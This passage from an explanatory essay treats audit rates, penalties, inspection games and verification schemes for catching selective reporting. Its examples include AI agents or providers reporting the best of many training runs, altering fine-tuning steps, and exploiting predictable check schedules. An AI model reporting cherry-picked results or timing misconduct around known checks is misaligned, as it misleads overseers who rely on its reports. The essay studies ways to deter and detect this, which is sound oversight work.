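| 35% | 100 | 3.3% | 0.16% | 0.16 |
| 35% | 1,000 | 0.33% | 0.017% | 0.17 |

Doubling the detection probability halves both the number of checks and the loss to honest senders. Raising the penalty tenfold reduces the number of checks even more, but an honest sender's average loss rises slightly, towards a limit of fG/(d − f), or 0.17. Honest senders also then face a small chance of a ruinous loss. With the heaviest penalty in the table, about one honest report in 6,000 loses its sender a thousand times what selection would have gained. If the receiver raised the penalty to 100 and kept checking 30% of reports, honest senders would lose 1.5 per report on average, which is more than they would gain from selection.

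In the previous calculations, more fresh runs per check improved detection only a little. With one fresh run instead of four, the test detects 25% of best-of-ten reports, and the receiver has to check 44% of reports. That averages 0.44 fresh runs per report, so checking more reports with one run each takes fewer runs overall. But it raises an honest sender's average loss to 0.22.

Checking a sender's reports in batches reduces both the number of fresh runs and an honest sender's average penalty. Suppose the receiver checks either all ten of a sender's reports or none of them, with four fresh runs each, and sets a penalty of 100 for the batch. The test almost always flags a sender who selects every time, so checking 9.5% of batches would deter such a sender. A sender who selects in only one report out of ten is harder to deter, because the test flags them 11% of the time, not much more than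 the 5% for an honest sender. To make even one selective report unprofitable, the receiver has to check about 17% of batches. That still averages only 0.7 fresh runs per report, and an honest sender's average penalty per report drops from 0.15 to 0.09.

The trade-off between the chance and the size of a punishment comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if its expected utility (the probability-weighted average of how much they value each possible outcome) is higher than that of their alternatives. Halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine saves money on police and courts, and it leaves the temptation unchanged for anyone who is *risk neutral*, meaning that only the average outcome matters to them. So if offenders are risk neutral, the cheapest policy is to convict very few people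 and punish them very severely. The argument is even stronger if offenders dislike risk.

Becker doubted that real offenders fit this description. Data on seven serious crimes in US states suggested that the chance of conviction deterred people more than the severity of the sentence, which in this theory means that they like risk. If so, moderate punishments with a real chance of conviction are better. Becker also assumed in his basic model that only offenders are punished. With a noisy test for selective reporting, some honest senders are punished too, and a very heavy penalty may drive honest senders away.

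Becker sought the policy that minimises the combined loss from offences, enforcement and punishments, not one that prevents every offence. Similarly, a receiver could reasonably tolerate some selective reporting where it does little harm, for instance where runs barely differ.

Economists later studied contracts in which one side has private information and the other can pay to verify it, a problem known as *costly state verification*. In Townsend's (1979) model, a lender can't see a borrower's profits without paying for an inspection. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender inspects only if the borrower claims it can't pay. Mookherjee and Png (1989) allowed random inspections and found that they did better than guaranteed ones. In their model, the inspector should also reward people whose reports prove true.

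A reward for passing can replace part of the penalty. If the receiver pays a bonus B for each checked report that passes, honest senders collect it more often than selective ones, and L + B replaces L in the deterrence condition. With a penalty of 9 and a bonus of 1, the required rate is still 30%, but an honest sender gains 0.15 per report on average instead of losing 0.15. The receiver pays for the difference, which may be worthwhile if it wants honest senders to keep submitting.

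### When the receiver is free not to check

These calculations assume that the receiver is committed to the re-run rate it announces. Without that commitment, the receiver has a reason to stop checking once senders believe the announcement and report honestly, because re-runs then cost money and turn up only false alarms. Senders who expect the checks to stop will go back to reporting selectively.

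Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. If senders are always honest, the receiver prefers not to check, but if the receiver never checks, senders prefer to report selectively. If they always do so, the receiver prefers to check, and if it always checks, they prefer to be honest. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, both sides choose at random. Each side's probabilities must make the other indifferent between its two options, because otherwise the other would always pick the better one.

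By the deterrence condition, the sender is indifferent when the receiver checks 30% of reports. To find the probability s that the sender selects, suppose that the receiver loses 10 from an undetected selective report, that flagging the report avoids the whole loss, and that a re-run costs 0.7. A re-run then saves the receiver 0.35 × 10 × s on average. Senders therefore select in 20% of their reports, the rate at which this saving equals the cost of the re-run. If they selected less often, a re-run would cost more than it saves.

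A heavier penalty doesn't reduce selection in this game. If L rises from 10 to 100, the receiver checks only 3.3% of reports and senders still select in 20%, because the selection rate depends on the receiver's costs and benefits. Cheaper or more accurate re-runs do reduce selection. For example, doubling the detection probability to 70% would halve it to 10%.

Penalties matter more when the inspector keeps the money. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, analyses ticket checks on public transport in Munich. In equilibrium, the share of passengers checked equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share travelling without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of 3, a fine of 60 and a cost of 1.50 per check, inspectors would check 5% of passengers, and 2.5% would have no ticket. A larger fine reduces fare-dodging because it makes each check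 more profitable for the transport company. A journal collects nothing when it retracts a paper, so a harsher penalty would not make its checks more profitable.

In this equilibrium the fines should exactly cover the cost of the inspectors, but Munich's treasurer complained in 1997 that they covered only about half of it. Avenhaus suggests that habitual fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors in time, and that the inspectors took too little account of when and how people travelled. Similarly, if senders can predict which reports the receiver will check, the checks deter them less than the nominal rate implies.

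Making re-runs free wouldn't eliminate selection either, if false alarms harm the receiver. Avenhaus shows this in a model of arms-control inspections that leaves out the cost of inspecting. An inspector who expected full compliance could find only false alarms, and so would prefer not to inspect. In the running example, if a false alarm reduced the receiver's payoff by 1 and re-runs were free, senders would still select 1.4% of the time.

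### Committing to a rate

If the receiver can commit to checking just over 30% of reports, senders do better by being honest. The receiver's only loss then comes from the re-runs, at about 0.21 per report, compared with an average loss of 2 per report without commitment. Commitment therefore cuts the receiver's losses by about nine tenths, while the sender's expected payoff stays at about −0.15.

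von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves a general version of this result. The inspector commits to the same inspection probability it would have used without commitment, and does better because the other side now complies. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this arrangement leadership, since the inspector moves first by announcing its strategy.

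The idea came from arms control. In 1962 Dresher, at the RAND Corporation, studied an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover. The inspected party can count the inspections and chooses when to cheat. In 1966 Maschler showed that the inspector does better by announcing and committing to a random schedule. The inspected party then complies while any inspections remain and cheats once they run out.

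That last detail is a reason not to give each sender a fixed, visible quota of checks. Suppose a receiver has one check for ten reports, the sender plans to select once, the check is certain to expose selection, and the penalty equals the gain. By von Stengel's formula, the receiver should use the check on each of the first nine reports with probability 1/11 and on the tenth with probability 2/11. The sender's expected payoff is still 9/11 of the gain, because it can wait until the check has been used and then select safely. If the receiver instead makes a fresh random draw for each report, the sender can't use earlier checks to predict whether the next report will be checked.

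Senders also need a way to confirm that the receiver checks reports at the announced rate. A receiver that picks reports in private can save money by skipping checks, and senders have reason to suspect that it will. Von Stengel imagines using a roulette wheel, or another random device whose odds both sides can verify.

A receiver can also commit to how strict its test will be. In Avenhaus's version of the arms-control game, the inspector always inspects and announces the false-alarm probability it will accept. Its best choice is the probability at which the other side is just willing to comply. In the running example with a penalty of 10, a receiver that re-ran every report could raise its threshold until the test flagged only 1.2% of honest reports and 10% of selective ones. This would be just enough to deter selection, and honest senders would lose 0.12 on average instead of 0.15. But it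 would take four fresh runs per report instead of 1.2.

### Audit rates in outsourced computing

Customers who pay others to run computations face a similar problem, because a provider can save money by skipping work and returning a plausible answer. They have an advantage over someone checking research for selective reporting, because a computation often has only one correct result and a good check therefore seldom flags honest work.

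Nix and Kantarcioglu (2012), in *Efficient Query Verification on Outsourced Data*, consider a client who pays a cloud provider to answer database queries. The contract announces how often the client will check. The client first compares the answer with an estimate from a small sample of the data, and orders a full audit if the two disagree. Only a provider that fails the audit pays a fine, so an honest provider never does. The lowest rate that deters cheating is

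saving from cheating / [d × (fine + cost of the audit + price of the query)],

where d is the chance that the sample check catches a false answer. If cheating saves 0.5, the fine is 7, the audit costs 2, the query costs 1 and d is 80%, the client needs to check about 6% of queries. A larger fine can make the rate as small as the client likes, without the burden on honest providers that false alarms would create.

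A fuller audit can't remove false alarms about selective reporting in the same way, because even with unlimited fresh runs, an auditor can't distinguish a lucky single run from the best of ten runs.

Another option is to give the same task to two providers and compare their answers. Nix and Kantarcioglu show that the client needs to do this only occasionally if the providers don't collude. Fernández Anta, Georgiou and Mosteiro (2013), in *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion*, consider workers who can agree on a false answer and outvote an honest one. They find that when the result has to be correct every time, it is often better to give the task to a single worker and verify the answer at random. The chance of verification can be arbitrarily small for volunteer projects, such as the search for extraterrestrial signals in radio data, but may need to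 be large for paid contractors.

AI training is especially expensive to check. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents a system for checking a provider that fine-tunes a language model for a client. The provider records every training step, saves the model's full state at regular intervals and seals the records cryptographically, so that any later change would show. The auditor picks steps at random only after the records are sealed. To replay a step, the auditor loads the last state saved before it and repeats the training from there. On matching hardware and software, this should give exactly the same numbers.

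If the auditor draws 10 of 200 steps and the provider has altered k of them, the chance of drawing at least one altered step is

1 − C(200 − k, 10) / C(200, 10),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. Xia and colleagues combine this with the deterrence condition, assuming no false alarms and a certain audit.

| Altered steps | Chance of detection | Penalty needed, relative to the total gain | Penalty needed, relative to the gain per step |
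|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 19 | 19 |
| 5 | 22.83% | 3.38 | 16.9 |
| 10 | 40.85% | 1.45 | 14.5 |

The last column assumes that each altered step saves the provider the same amount. A penalty of just over 19 times that saving would deter all three kinds of cheating, even though the audit would usually miss a single altered step. Finding one altered step with 90% probability would require replaying 180 of the 200 steps. Deterring cheating therefore takes far fewer replays than reliably detecting it, but only if someone can enforce the penalty. Xia and colleagues did not test whether such penalties change providers' behaviour.

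They tested whether the provider's own records could help choose the steps. Their sampler draws more heavily from steps with unusual changes in the model's error or in the size of its updates. When the provider had altered the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, an audit with a 90% chance of drawing an altered step took 49% or 67% less time than with uniform sampling, depending on the number of alterations. When the provider had skipped updates instead, the records contained little sign of it, and the audit took 38% longer. The sample sizes in these comparisons were calculated with knowledge of which steps had been altered, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

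An audit rate can also depend on how much the provider has to lose. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, design a market in which owners of idle graphics cards run AI models for strangers. The market holds back each payment for seven days, and a worker caught cheating forfeits all unpaid earnings. If those earnings total E and the worker gains g by cheating on a job, an audit rate of g/(dE) is enough to deter cheating.

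A busy worker has more unpaid earnings to forfeit, so the market can check a smaller share of its jobs. That share falls in proportion to the number of jobs, so the number of checks per day stays the same. Suppose a worker gains as much by cheating on a job as the job pays, checks catch 90% of cheating, and the market doubles the minimum rate for safety. The market then needs about 0.32 re-runs per worker per day, which is one job in 630 for a worker who does 200 a day and one in 63,000 for a worker who does 20,000. New workers have nothing to forfeit, so the market always checks their first job and checks later ones less and less often. A worker doing 200 jobs a day goes through about 16 re-runs before its unpaid earnings level off.

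The market also makes its commitment public. It selects jobs to check using a random number that nobody knows until the results are on record. Anyone can repeat the calculation to see whether the market skipped a check or singled out a worker.

False alarms also limit this design. The audit rate must be high enough to deter cheating but low enough that honest workers accept the risk of wrongly losing their earnings. Both limits fall in proportion as earnings accumulate, so holding payments for longer can't raise the maximum above the minimum. Lin and Zhang show that a workable rate exists only if f/d, the ratio of the false-alarm rate to the detection rate, is no larger than the share of income an honest worker will accept losing, divided by the gain from cheating as a share of the payment. If workers accept a loss of 1% and cheating gains as much as the job pays, a check that catches 90%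 of cheating must flag no more than 0.9% of honest jobs.

The best-of-ten test is far from that standard, with an f/d of 14%. A research funder could still apply the general idea by checking established laboratories less often, because they have more funding at stake. But each false alarm would then cost an honest laboratory more, and an established laboratory may have more to gain from an impressive result.

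### Certified runs in secure hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a computer's processor that the machine's owner can't read or alter. It can issue a cryptographic certificate proving that a particular program ran there and produced a particular output. Li (2025), in *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia*, proposes that authors run their code on their data in such an environment and send the certificate to the journal, which can verify it in milliseconds.

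Li tried this on papers from *Management Science* that had public data and code. High-school interns who had never used the technology did the work, and most of them succeeded, at an average cost of $1.35 to $1.80 per paper. The failures were mostly due to software missing from the authors' files. The journal charges a $79 submission fee to help pay for its existing checks. Because the journal never has to see the data, certificates would also cover confidential data, which journals often exempt from checking.

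At that price a journal can require a certificate for every paper, and almost any mismatch between the program's output and the reported result will show. For this kind of fault, p and d are therefore both close to one, and false alarms are rare. Almost any penalty then satisfies the deterrence condition, and Li finds the same in a model of author behaviour.

However, the certificate is in effect a very reliable reproduction, not a replication, so it gives no protection against unreported runs. If an author trains a model with ten seeds and submits only the best run, the certificate is valid because the program did produce that output. The probability of detecting selective reporting is zero, so no audit rate can deter it. Counting the runs inside the secure environment wouldn't help much, because the author could try all ten seeds on an ordinary computer and run only the best one in the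 secure environment.

### Paying by the re-run

Flagging a report turns a gap of any size into a yes-or-no verdict, which is where false alarms come from. If the sender's reward is money or some other divisible credit, the receiver can use the gap itself. The sender first receives a reward equal to the reported result. With probability p, the receiver then replicates the work and deducts

gap / p.

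If the replication does better than the report, the gap is negative and the sender receives a bonus. The expected deduction is p × (gap/p), which equals the gap. So the expected reward is the reported result minus the gap, which is the replication's result, and on average that equals the true value. This holds for any p above zero and any reported result. Survey statisticians do the same when they divide each sampled value by its chance of entering the sample.

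Suppose the receiver checks 10% of reports, and a training change is truly worth 1 point. A sender who reports the best of ten runs claims 2.54 points on average. Nine times in ten it keeps the full 2.54. Otherwise the receiver finds an average gap of 1.54, deducts 15.4 and leaves the sender with −12.86. The average reward is 0.9 × 2.54 − 0.1 × 12.86, or 1 point. An honest sender who makes one run and reports it also averages 1 point. Since the other nine runs use compute without raising the average reward, the sender has no reason to make them.

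This payment doesn't discourage useful searching. A sender who tries ten changes and finds one that is truly better is paid its full value, but isn't paid for the part of the lead that came from luck.

The drawback of checking less often is that it makes the reward more variable. For a given gap, randomly choosing whether to check adds gap² × (1 − p)/p to the variance of the reward, which grows roughly as 1/p when p is small. The next table gives the standard deviation of the reward for a change worth 1 point, with four fresh runs per check.

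| Audit probability | Average reward | Standard deviation, one run reported honestly | Standard deviation, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| 1% | 1 | 11.1 | 17.1 |

The two senders are equally well off only if they are risk neutral. A sender who dislikes risk would prefer honest reporting, because its payoff varies less, but might refuse to take part when p is small. A sender who enjoys risk, like the offenders in Becker's data, might prefer to report the best of ten because it is the larger gamble.

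The scheme also requires that senders can pay what they owe. If the receiver can withhold a reward but can't collect a debt, the worst outcome for the selective sender in the example is zero instead of −12.86. Its average reward is then about 2.3 points, so selective reporting is profitable again. Settling accounts only after many reports reduces this problem. Over 100 reports worth 1 point each, an honest sender's total averages 100 with a standard deviation of 34, so it would very rarely end up owing anything.

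The receiver also has to check reports at the rate it announces. If it announces a 10% rate and divides the gap by 0.1 but checks only 5% of reports, it deducts only half of the exaggeration on average. The best-of-ten sender then earns an average of 1.77 points for a change worth 1. A systematic difference between the two setups also biases the reward. If the same change scores half a point lower on the receiver's computers than on the sender's, every sender loses half a point per report on average, whatever the audit rate.

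## Choosing which results to check and who checks them

An audit rate sets how many reports the receiver re-runs, but the receiver must still choose which ones. It could pick reports at random, those with the highest stakes, or those that look least reliable. It also needs someone to re-run them, such as a volunteer, a paid checker or even the sender.

### Random, consequential or doubtful

If the receiver picks reports to re-run at random, any sender's report might be checked. If the receiver re-runs only important reports, senders can safely report selectively in the others. A random sample also lets the receiver estimate what share of all reports would fail a re-run, which a sample of suspicious reports does not.

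However, checking every report at the same random rate wastes checks when the stakes differ. Suppose a receiver gets 1,000 reports a year. Selective reporting gains the sender 1 on 900 of them and 10 on the other 100, which influence larger decisions. The penalty is 100, and the receiver uses the four-run test for best-of-ten reporting. The deterrence condition requires the receiver to check 3.3% of the ordinary reports and 30% of the consequential ones, or about 60 checks in all. A single rate high enough for the consequential reports would take about 300 checks.

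Checking doubtful reports finds more failures per check, and it makes each flag more believable. The four-run test flags 35% of selective reports and 5% of honest ones. If 2% of the checked reports are selective, seven flags in eight are false alarms. If half are selective, seven flags in eight are correct. (A receiver who picks reports because the results look too good also has to raise the threshold to allow for regression to the mean.)

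The reports most worth checking aren't the ones most likely to be false. Suppose the receiver gains S by relying on a true result and loses S by relying on a false one, and π is the probability that the result is true. Without a check, it relies on the result only if π is above one half, and expects to gain S(2π − 1). With a perfect check, it relies on the result only if it is true, and expects πS. The check is therefore worth

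S × min(π, 1 − π).

For a given stake, a check is most valuable when the result is as likely to be true as false. A result with a 5% chance of being true is no more worth checking than one with a 95% chance, because the receiver can ignore the unlikely result. A larger stake can easily matter more than greater doubt. A check is worth 5 for a result that is 95% likely to be true with a stake of 100, but only 1 for a result that is 50% likely to be true with a stake of 2.

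A receiver who can run 100 checks could combine all three approaches. About 60 random checks, at the two rates above, would deter selective reporting everywhere and limit the damage where it would be greatest. The other 40 could go to the reports where a check would be most useful. To estimate the overall failure rate, the receiver should leave out those 40 and weight each randomly checked report by the inverse of its chance of being drawn. Each ordinary report in the sample would then represent about 30 others, and each consequential one about three.

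### Forecasting which results will fail

To target doubtful results, the receiver needs a way to identify them. SCORE tested two ways of collecting human forecasts of whether a claim would replicate. In repliCATS, groups judged each claim after a structured discussion. In Replication Markets, people traded contracts on the outcomes. The Center for Open Science reports that the two methods were right 76% and 78% of the time. Each figure comes from the method's best-performing metric, so a metric chosen in advance might have done a little worse. About half of SCORE's replications succeeded, so always guessing the same outcome would have been right about half the time.

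Suppose forecasts are right 77% of the time, whether or not the result would replicate. If half of all results would fail, 100 random checks find 50 failures, and 100 checks of results that forecasters expect to fail find 77. If only 10% would fail, random checks find 10 failures and targeted checks find 27. That is a useful gain, but forecasts this accurate still can't replace checks, because when half of all results would fail, so would 23% of those that forecasters expect to hold up.

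SCORE also tested three automated methods of predicting whether results would replicate: Synthetic Markets, MACROSCORE and A+. None was consistently effective, although earlier studies had suggested that such methods could do this well.

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, tested whether people and AI agents would do better together. They set up prediction markets in which a contract paid a dollar if a study replicated, so the contract's price served as an estimate of the probability. A program sold the contracts and adjusted the prices after every trade. Under the rule it used, if traders hold R contracts on success and N on failure, a success contract costs

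e^(R/m) / (e^(R/m) + e^(N/m))

dollars, where m controls how fast prices move. With m at 10, ten purchases on one side move the price from 50 cents to 73.

The agents were simple trading rules, not language models. Each represented a study from a set of 402 earlier replications and bet that a new paper would have the same outcome as that study, but only when the two were similar on 41 features, such as the strength of the statistics, the authors' records and the journal. Training kept the agents that made money and created variations of them. In April 2023, 97 researchers traded alongside the agents on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields, before the outcomes were public. The next table gives the average distance between the final price and the outcome (one for a success, zero for a failure).

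| Field | People only | People and agents | Agents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.378 | 0.523 | 0.528 |
| Economics | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.452 |
| Sociology | 0.536 | 0.424 | 0.472 |
| Political science | not run | 0.386 | 0.480 |
| Education | not run | 0.488 | 0.458 |
| Marketing | not run | 0.490 | 0.430 |

The results don't support the conclusion by Chakravorti and colleagues that the mixed markets consistently matched or beat the others. Most of the markets did only slightly better than a forecaster who always answered "50%", who would have an error of 0.5. Counting any price above 50 cents as a prediction of success, the mixed markets were right on 16 of the 30 claims, and the agents alone were right on 17. The agents predicted success for all 30, as Chocolate Lobster, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PREreview of Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*,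 a public review whose first author uses a pseudonym. They also note that the study gives no margins of error, and that five claims per field are too few to rank the methods.

The human-only result in sociology may also contain a mistake. For one claim, the study lists a final price of 0.23 but a prediction that the claim would replicate. If the price was really 0.77, the human-only market's error in sociology falls from 0.536 to 0.428, almost level with the mixed market. The study therefore gives little reason to add agents of this kind to a human market, but it also provides little evidence about what current AI systems could forecast.

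### Why volunteers rarely check

In most of science, nobody assigns replications, so they happen only when a researcher decides to do one. Mueller-Langer, Fecher and colleagues (2017), in *The Economics of Replication*, searched the 50 leading economics journals for replications, counting reanalyses of the same data as well as studies with new data. Replications made up less than 0.1% of publications from 1974 to 2014, and no more than 0.26% in any year. If each replication covered one article, about one article in a thousand was checked. At that rate, with the four-run test, the penalty would have to be more than 3,000 times the gain to deter best-of-ten reporting.

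The volunteers were more likely to replicate articles with more citations and articles by authors at leading universities. Mueller-Langer and colleagues regard this as good for society, since influential results do more harm if they are wrong. But the volunteers were less likely to replicate articles in higher-ranked journals, perhaps because they expected to find fewer errors there. They checked a mixture of consequential and doubtful results and almost none at random, so researchers who published ordinary papers had little reason to fear a check.

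Rules requiring authors to share data had no significant effect on the number of replications, perhaps partly because journals didn't enforce them. Of 292 articles covered by such a rule, 37% had neither data nor code on the journal's website, although the data weren't proprietary. Replicators also need a reward for their work. Two of the journals had dropped their replication policies for lack of interest, and none of 36 research funders had an explicit policy on replication.

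Replicators have much more to gain from overturning a result than from confirming it. Galiani, Gertler and Romero (2017) surveyed journal editors about studies that re-run an article's code on its original data, in *Incentives for Replication in Economics*. Almost all the editors would in principle publish a study that overturned the original result, but only 29% would consider one that confirmed it. The researchers call this "overturn bias" and argue that it probably leads replicators to claim many mistakes that aren't there.

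A replicator who can publish only contradictions has the same incentive as a selective sender. Suppose the original result is sound, but each alternative analysis has an independent 5% chance of making it disappear. A replicator who tries ten and reports the most damaging one can appear to overturn the result 40% of the time. The receiver should therefore ask replicators for what it asks of senders, including a plan fixed in advance and a list of everything they tried.

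Druckman and colleagues found a "gotcha bias" among political scientists, which gives replicators a similar incentive. The bias can also get false positives published, because a replication that finds an effect by chance is more interesting to publish when the original study correctly found none.

Galiani, Gertler and Romero propose that journals take over this checking, between accepting a paper and publishing it. The checker's reward would then not depend on what they find, as long as the journal pays as readily for confirming a result as for finding an error.

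### Colleagues who would rather not look

*Above a Swamp* (Kiri, Lacetera and Zirulia, 2015) models the incentives of volunteers with an inspection game. A scientist chooses between careful and careless work, and a colleague chooses whether to verify it. Careful work is always sound and costs h more than careless work, which is sound with probability q. A publication is worth V to the scientist unless the colleague exposes a flaw. Verifying costs the colleague c and earns credit b if it exposes a flaw.

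When both choose at random, the equilibrium rates are

share of careless work = c / [(1 − q)b]

chance of verification = h / [(1 − q)V].

Suppose q is 0.2, b is 5, V is 10, and c and h are both 1. Then 25% of the work is careless, 20% of papers are flawed, and colleagues verify 12.5% of papers. Halving the value of a publication, as critics of "publish or perish" might recommend, leaves the share of careless work at 25% but doubles the chance of verification, so colleagues find more of the flaws. Halving the cost of verification halves the share of careless work.

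If verification costs more than 4 in this example, colleagues never do it and all work is careless. Nobody then exposes flaws, so the field looks healthy. Kiri and colleagues conclude that readers should worry about a field with no detected errors, because every equilibrium of their basic model includes some low-quality work.

Adding more colleagues doesn't necessarily help. If five colleagues all verified the same paper and shared the credit equally, each would expect a reward of at most 0.8 for effort valued at 1, so some would leave the job to the others. Colleagues who deal with each other repeatedly can also come to tacitly agree not to check each other's work.

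*Collusive and Adversarial Replication* (2023) examines such ties in more detail. In its model, a researcher whose idea has failed can report the failure or falsely report success. A replicator then decides whether to check the paper. The replicator's tie to the researcher, θ, ranges from 0 for a stranger to 1 for a close ally. A replicator who doesn't check gets a payoff of θ from the researcher's success. Checking reduces the replicator's payoff by κ. Exposing a false report adds 1 but subtracts θ because it harms the researcher, while confirming a true report adds θ + χ.

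Suppose the replicator expects every researcher to report success, and a share β of the ideas are true. Comparing the payoffs, the replicator checks only if θ is no higher than

[β(χ − κ) + (1 − β)(1 − κ)] / [2(1 − β)].

The formula printed in the paper omits the factor 1 − β from the denominator, but the paper's stated payoffs give the formula above. If β is 0.5, χ is 0.3 and κ is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.55. In a field where ties of every strength are equally common, 55% of replicators would check. In a close-knit field, where the chance that a tie is weaker than θ is θ⁵, only 5% would check.

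Suppose a researcher gains 1 point for honestly reporting a failure. A false report of success gains 2 points if it stands and loses 1 if a replicator exposes it. On average, false reporting then earns more than honest reporting if the chance of exposure is below one third. It fails in the first field but can persist in the second, where researchers can count on their friends not to check their results.

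The remedy is to assign some papers at random to an outside replicator who must check them. In the close-knit field, assigning 30% of papers raises the chance of exposure to one third, so researchers no longer gain from false reporting. The paper compares this to a police patrol, in contrast to the usual "fire alarm" system, in which checks happen only after someone complains. The terms come from a 1984 article by McCubbins and Schwartz on how the US Congress oversees government agencies. The model assumes that the outsider has no ties and always finds the truth. In a small speciality, anyone competent to check a paper may know its author, so the receiver might have to look in a neighbouring field and accept a less expert check.

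Kiri and colleagues warn that if journals certify the reliability of papers, scientists have less reason to verify them, and overall reliability may fall. This risk is serious only where volunteers do a lot of checking. In economics, replications were less than 0.1% of publications, so there was little voluntary checking to lose.

### Checkers who rarely find anything

If senders are mostly honest, the receiver can't easily tell whether a salaried checker is doing the work, because careful checking and no checking produce nearly the same record. Suppose 1% of reports contain an error. A checker who catches every error would still find none in 37% of batches of 100 reports, and a checker who approves everything unread would never find any.

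Paying checkers for each error they find doesn't solve this when errors are rare. If a careful check costs the checker 1 and finding an error earns 10, checking is worthwhile only if at least a tenth of reports contain an error. *Collusive and Adversarial Replication* also concludes that replicators check less when false reports are rarer. With the corrected cut-off, that conclusion holds only if confirming a result earns less than the check costs. The editors' answers to Galiani, Gertler and Romero suggest that this is often the case.

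The receiver can fix this by planting known errors. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. If the receiver adds errors to 10% of the reports in the example above, 11% contain an error, and careful checking is worthwhile again. The receiver can also use planted errors to measure how well a checker detects errors. A checker who catches 80% of errors would miss all of ten planted ones about once in ten million times. If a checker finds 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is about 68% to 99%.

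The receiver can test a checker by planting selectively reported results, for instance by training with a useless change on ten seeds and submitting only the best run. A diligent checker using the four-run test will flag only 35% of these, but the chance that it flags none out of ten is just 1.3%. The receiver should also plant reports it knows are honest. Otherwise, a checker can collect every bonus by flagging everything, which recreates overturn bias.

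The planted reports have to look like ordinary ones, or the checker will work hard only on the planted ones. The receiver needs a sealed list of the plants so that it can remove them before anyone relies on them. Planting also can't reveal kinds of errors that the receiver didn't think to plant, including mistakes that the sender and the checker both tend to make. These shared mistakes are a particular concern with AI checkers.

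### Making the sender repeat the work

A receiver can avoid hiring anyone to check a result by requiring the sender to succeed twice. The best-known example is the two-trial standard of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which long expected a company to show that a drug worked in two separate clinical trials. An ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in its favour in one trial. *Beyond the Two-Trials Rule* (2023) explains that if the trials are independent, the chance of this happening in both is 0.025², or about 0.06%.

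That figure assumes that the company runs exactly two trials. If it can run n trials and show only the successes, the chance of having at least two to show is

1 − 0.975ⁿ − n × 0.025 × 0.975ⁿ⁻¹.

| Trials run | Chance of at least one success | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 22.4% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 39.7% | 8.8% |

With ten trials to choose from, requiring two successes is no stricter than requiring one success in a single planned trial. Van Ravenzwaaij, a psychologist who studies drug approval, complains in *Pill or placebo*, an article in the University of Groningen's newspaper UKrant, that the FDA's policy doesn't specify whether the two successes are out of two trials, five or 20. The antidepressant citalopram had five trials, the number that *True and false positive rates for different criteria of evaluating statistical evidence* uses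 in its simulations. In *A simulation study of the strength of evidence*, Van Ravenzwaaij and Ioannidis (2017) also found that the strength of evidence from two significant trials, as measured by Bayes factors, can vary greatly.

The FDA has an advantage over a journal's readers because it often knows about failed trials. *Comparing the evidential strength for psychotropic drugs* counts 16 trials of paroxetine for depression, nine of which the FDA judged questionable or negative. The 16 trials together still gave very strong evidence that the drug worked. If the other seven were significant successes, an ineffective drug would have less than a one in ten million chance of doing as well. So failed trials are not always a reason to reject a drug, but reviewers need to know about them to distinguish a drug that succeeded in seven of 16 trials from one that succeeded in two of 20.

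The FDA no longer requires two trials by default. A 1997 law already let it accept one trial with other supporting evidence. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind an approval was one. In February 2026 two senior FDA officials made one trial with supporting evidence the default. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, acknowledge that a second trial cuts false positives from 250 to 6 per 10,000 ineffective drugs. But they argue that companies now understand much better how their drugs work and seldom test inert substances. They also point out that repeating a badly designed trial doesn't fix its design, and that a trial can cost $30 million to $150 million.

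The second trial helps more when a larger share of the drugs reaching this stage are ineffective. Suppose each trial has 90% power. If half the drugs are ineffective, 2.7% of those that pass one trial don't work, compared with 0.08% of those that pass two. If 90% are ineffective, the figures are 20% and 0.7%. Requiring a second trial also keeps some effective drugs from patients, since only 81% of effective drugs pass both.

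The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from June, says that a single trial may have to meet a stricter significance threshold than 2.5% when there was little reason beforehand to expect the drug to work. A threshold of 0.0625% would match the false-positive rate of two trials each held to 2.5%. The draft says that all relevant trials count, including unfavourable ones. The FDA prefers two trials with different designs to two identical ones, because an exact repeat can share the first trial's biases.

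The draft isn't binding, and the underlying law hasn't changed. *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a December 2026 trade article in Clinical Supply Leader, reports that the comment period closed in September and that both officials have since left their posts. The European Medicines Agency has accepted single trials since 2001 if the evidence is exceptionally compelling, but in September its leaders argued against making one trial a rigid default.

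The high cost of trials gives the FDA some protection that other receivers lack. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) models a company that knows its drug is useless. The company will not pay for a trial if the chance of passing by luck is below the trial's cost divided by the value of approval. Tetenov puts that ratio at about 15% for an average late-stage drug trial, which makes approval worth about seven times the cost of a trial. A company that kept testing a useless drug until it passed would need 40 trials on average for one success and 80 for two, so it would almost always lose money.

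In computing, another run may take almost no effort, so a sender can make 80 and report two. The receiver can prevent this by choosing the repeats itself. For example, an AI agent could submit its training change and code, and the receiver could name four random seeds for the agent to run. The agent does the computing but can't choose which results count. The receiver can then reproduce one or two of the runs, picked at random, to check that the agent reported them correctly.

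## How those being checked respond

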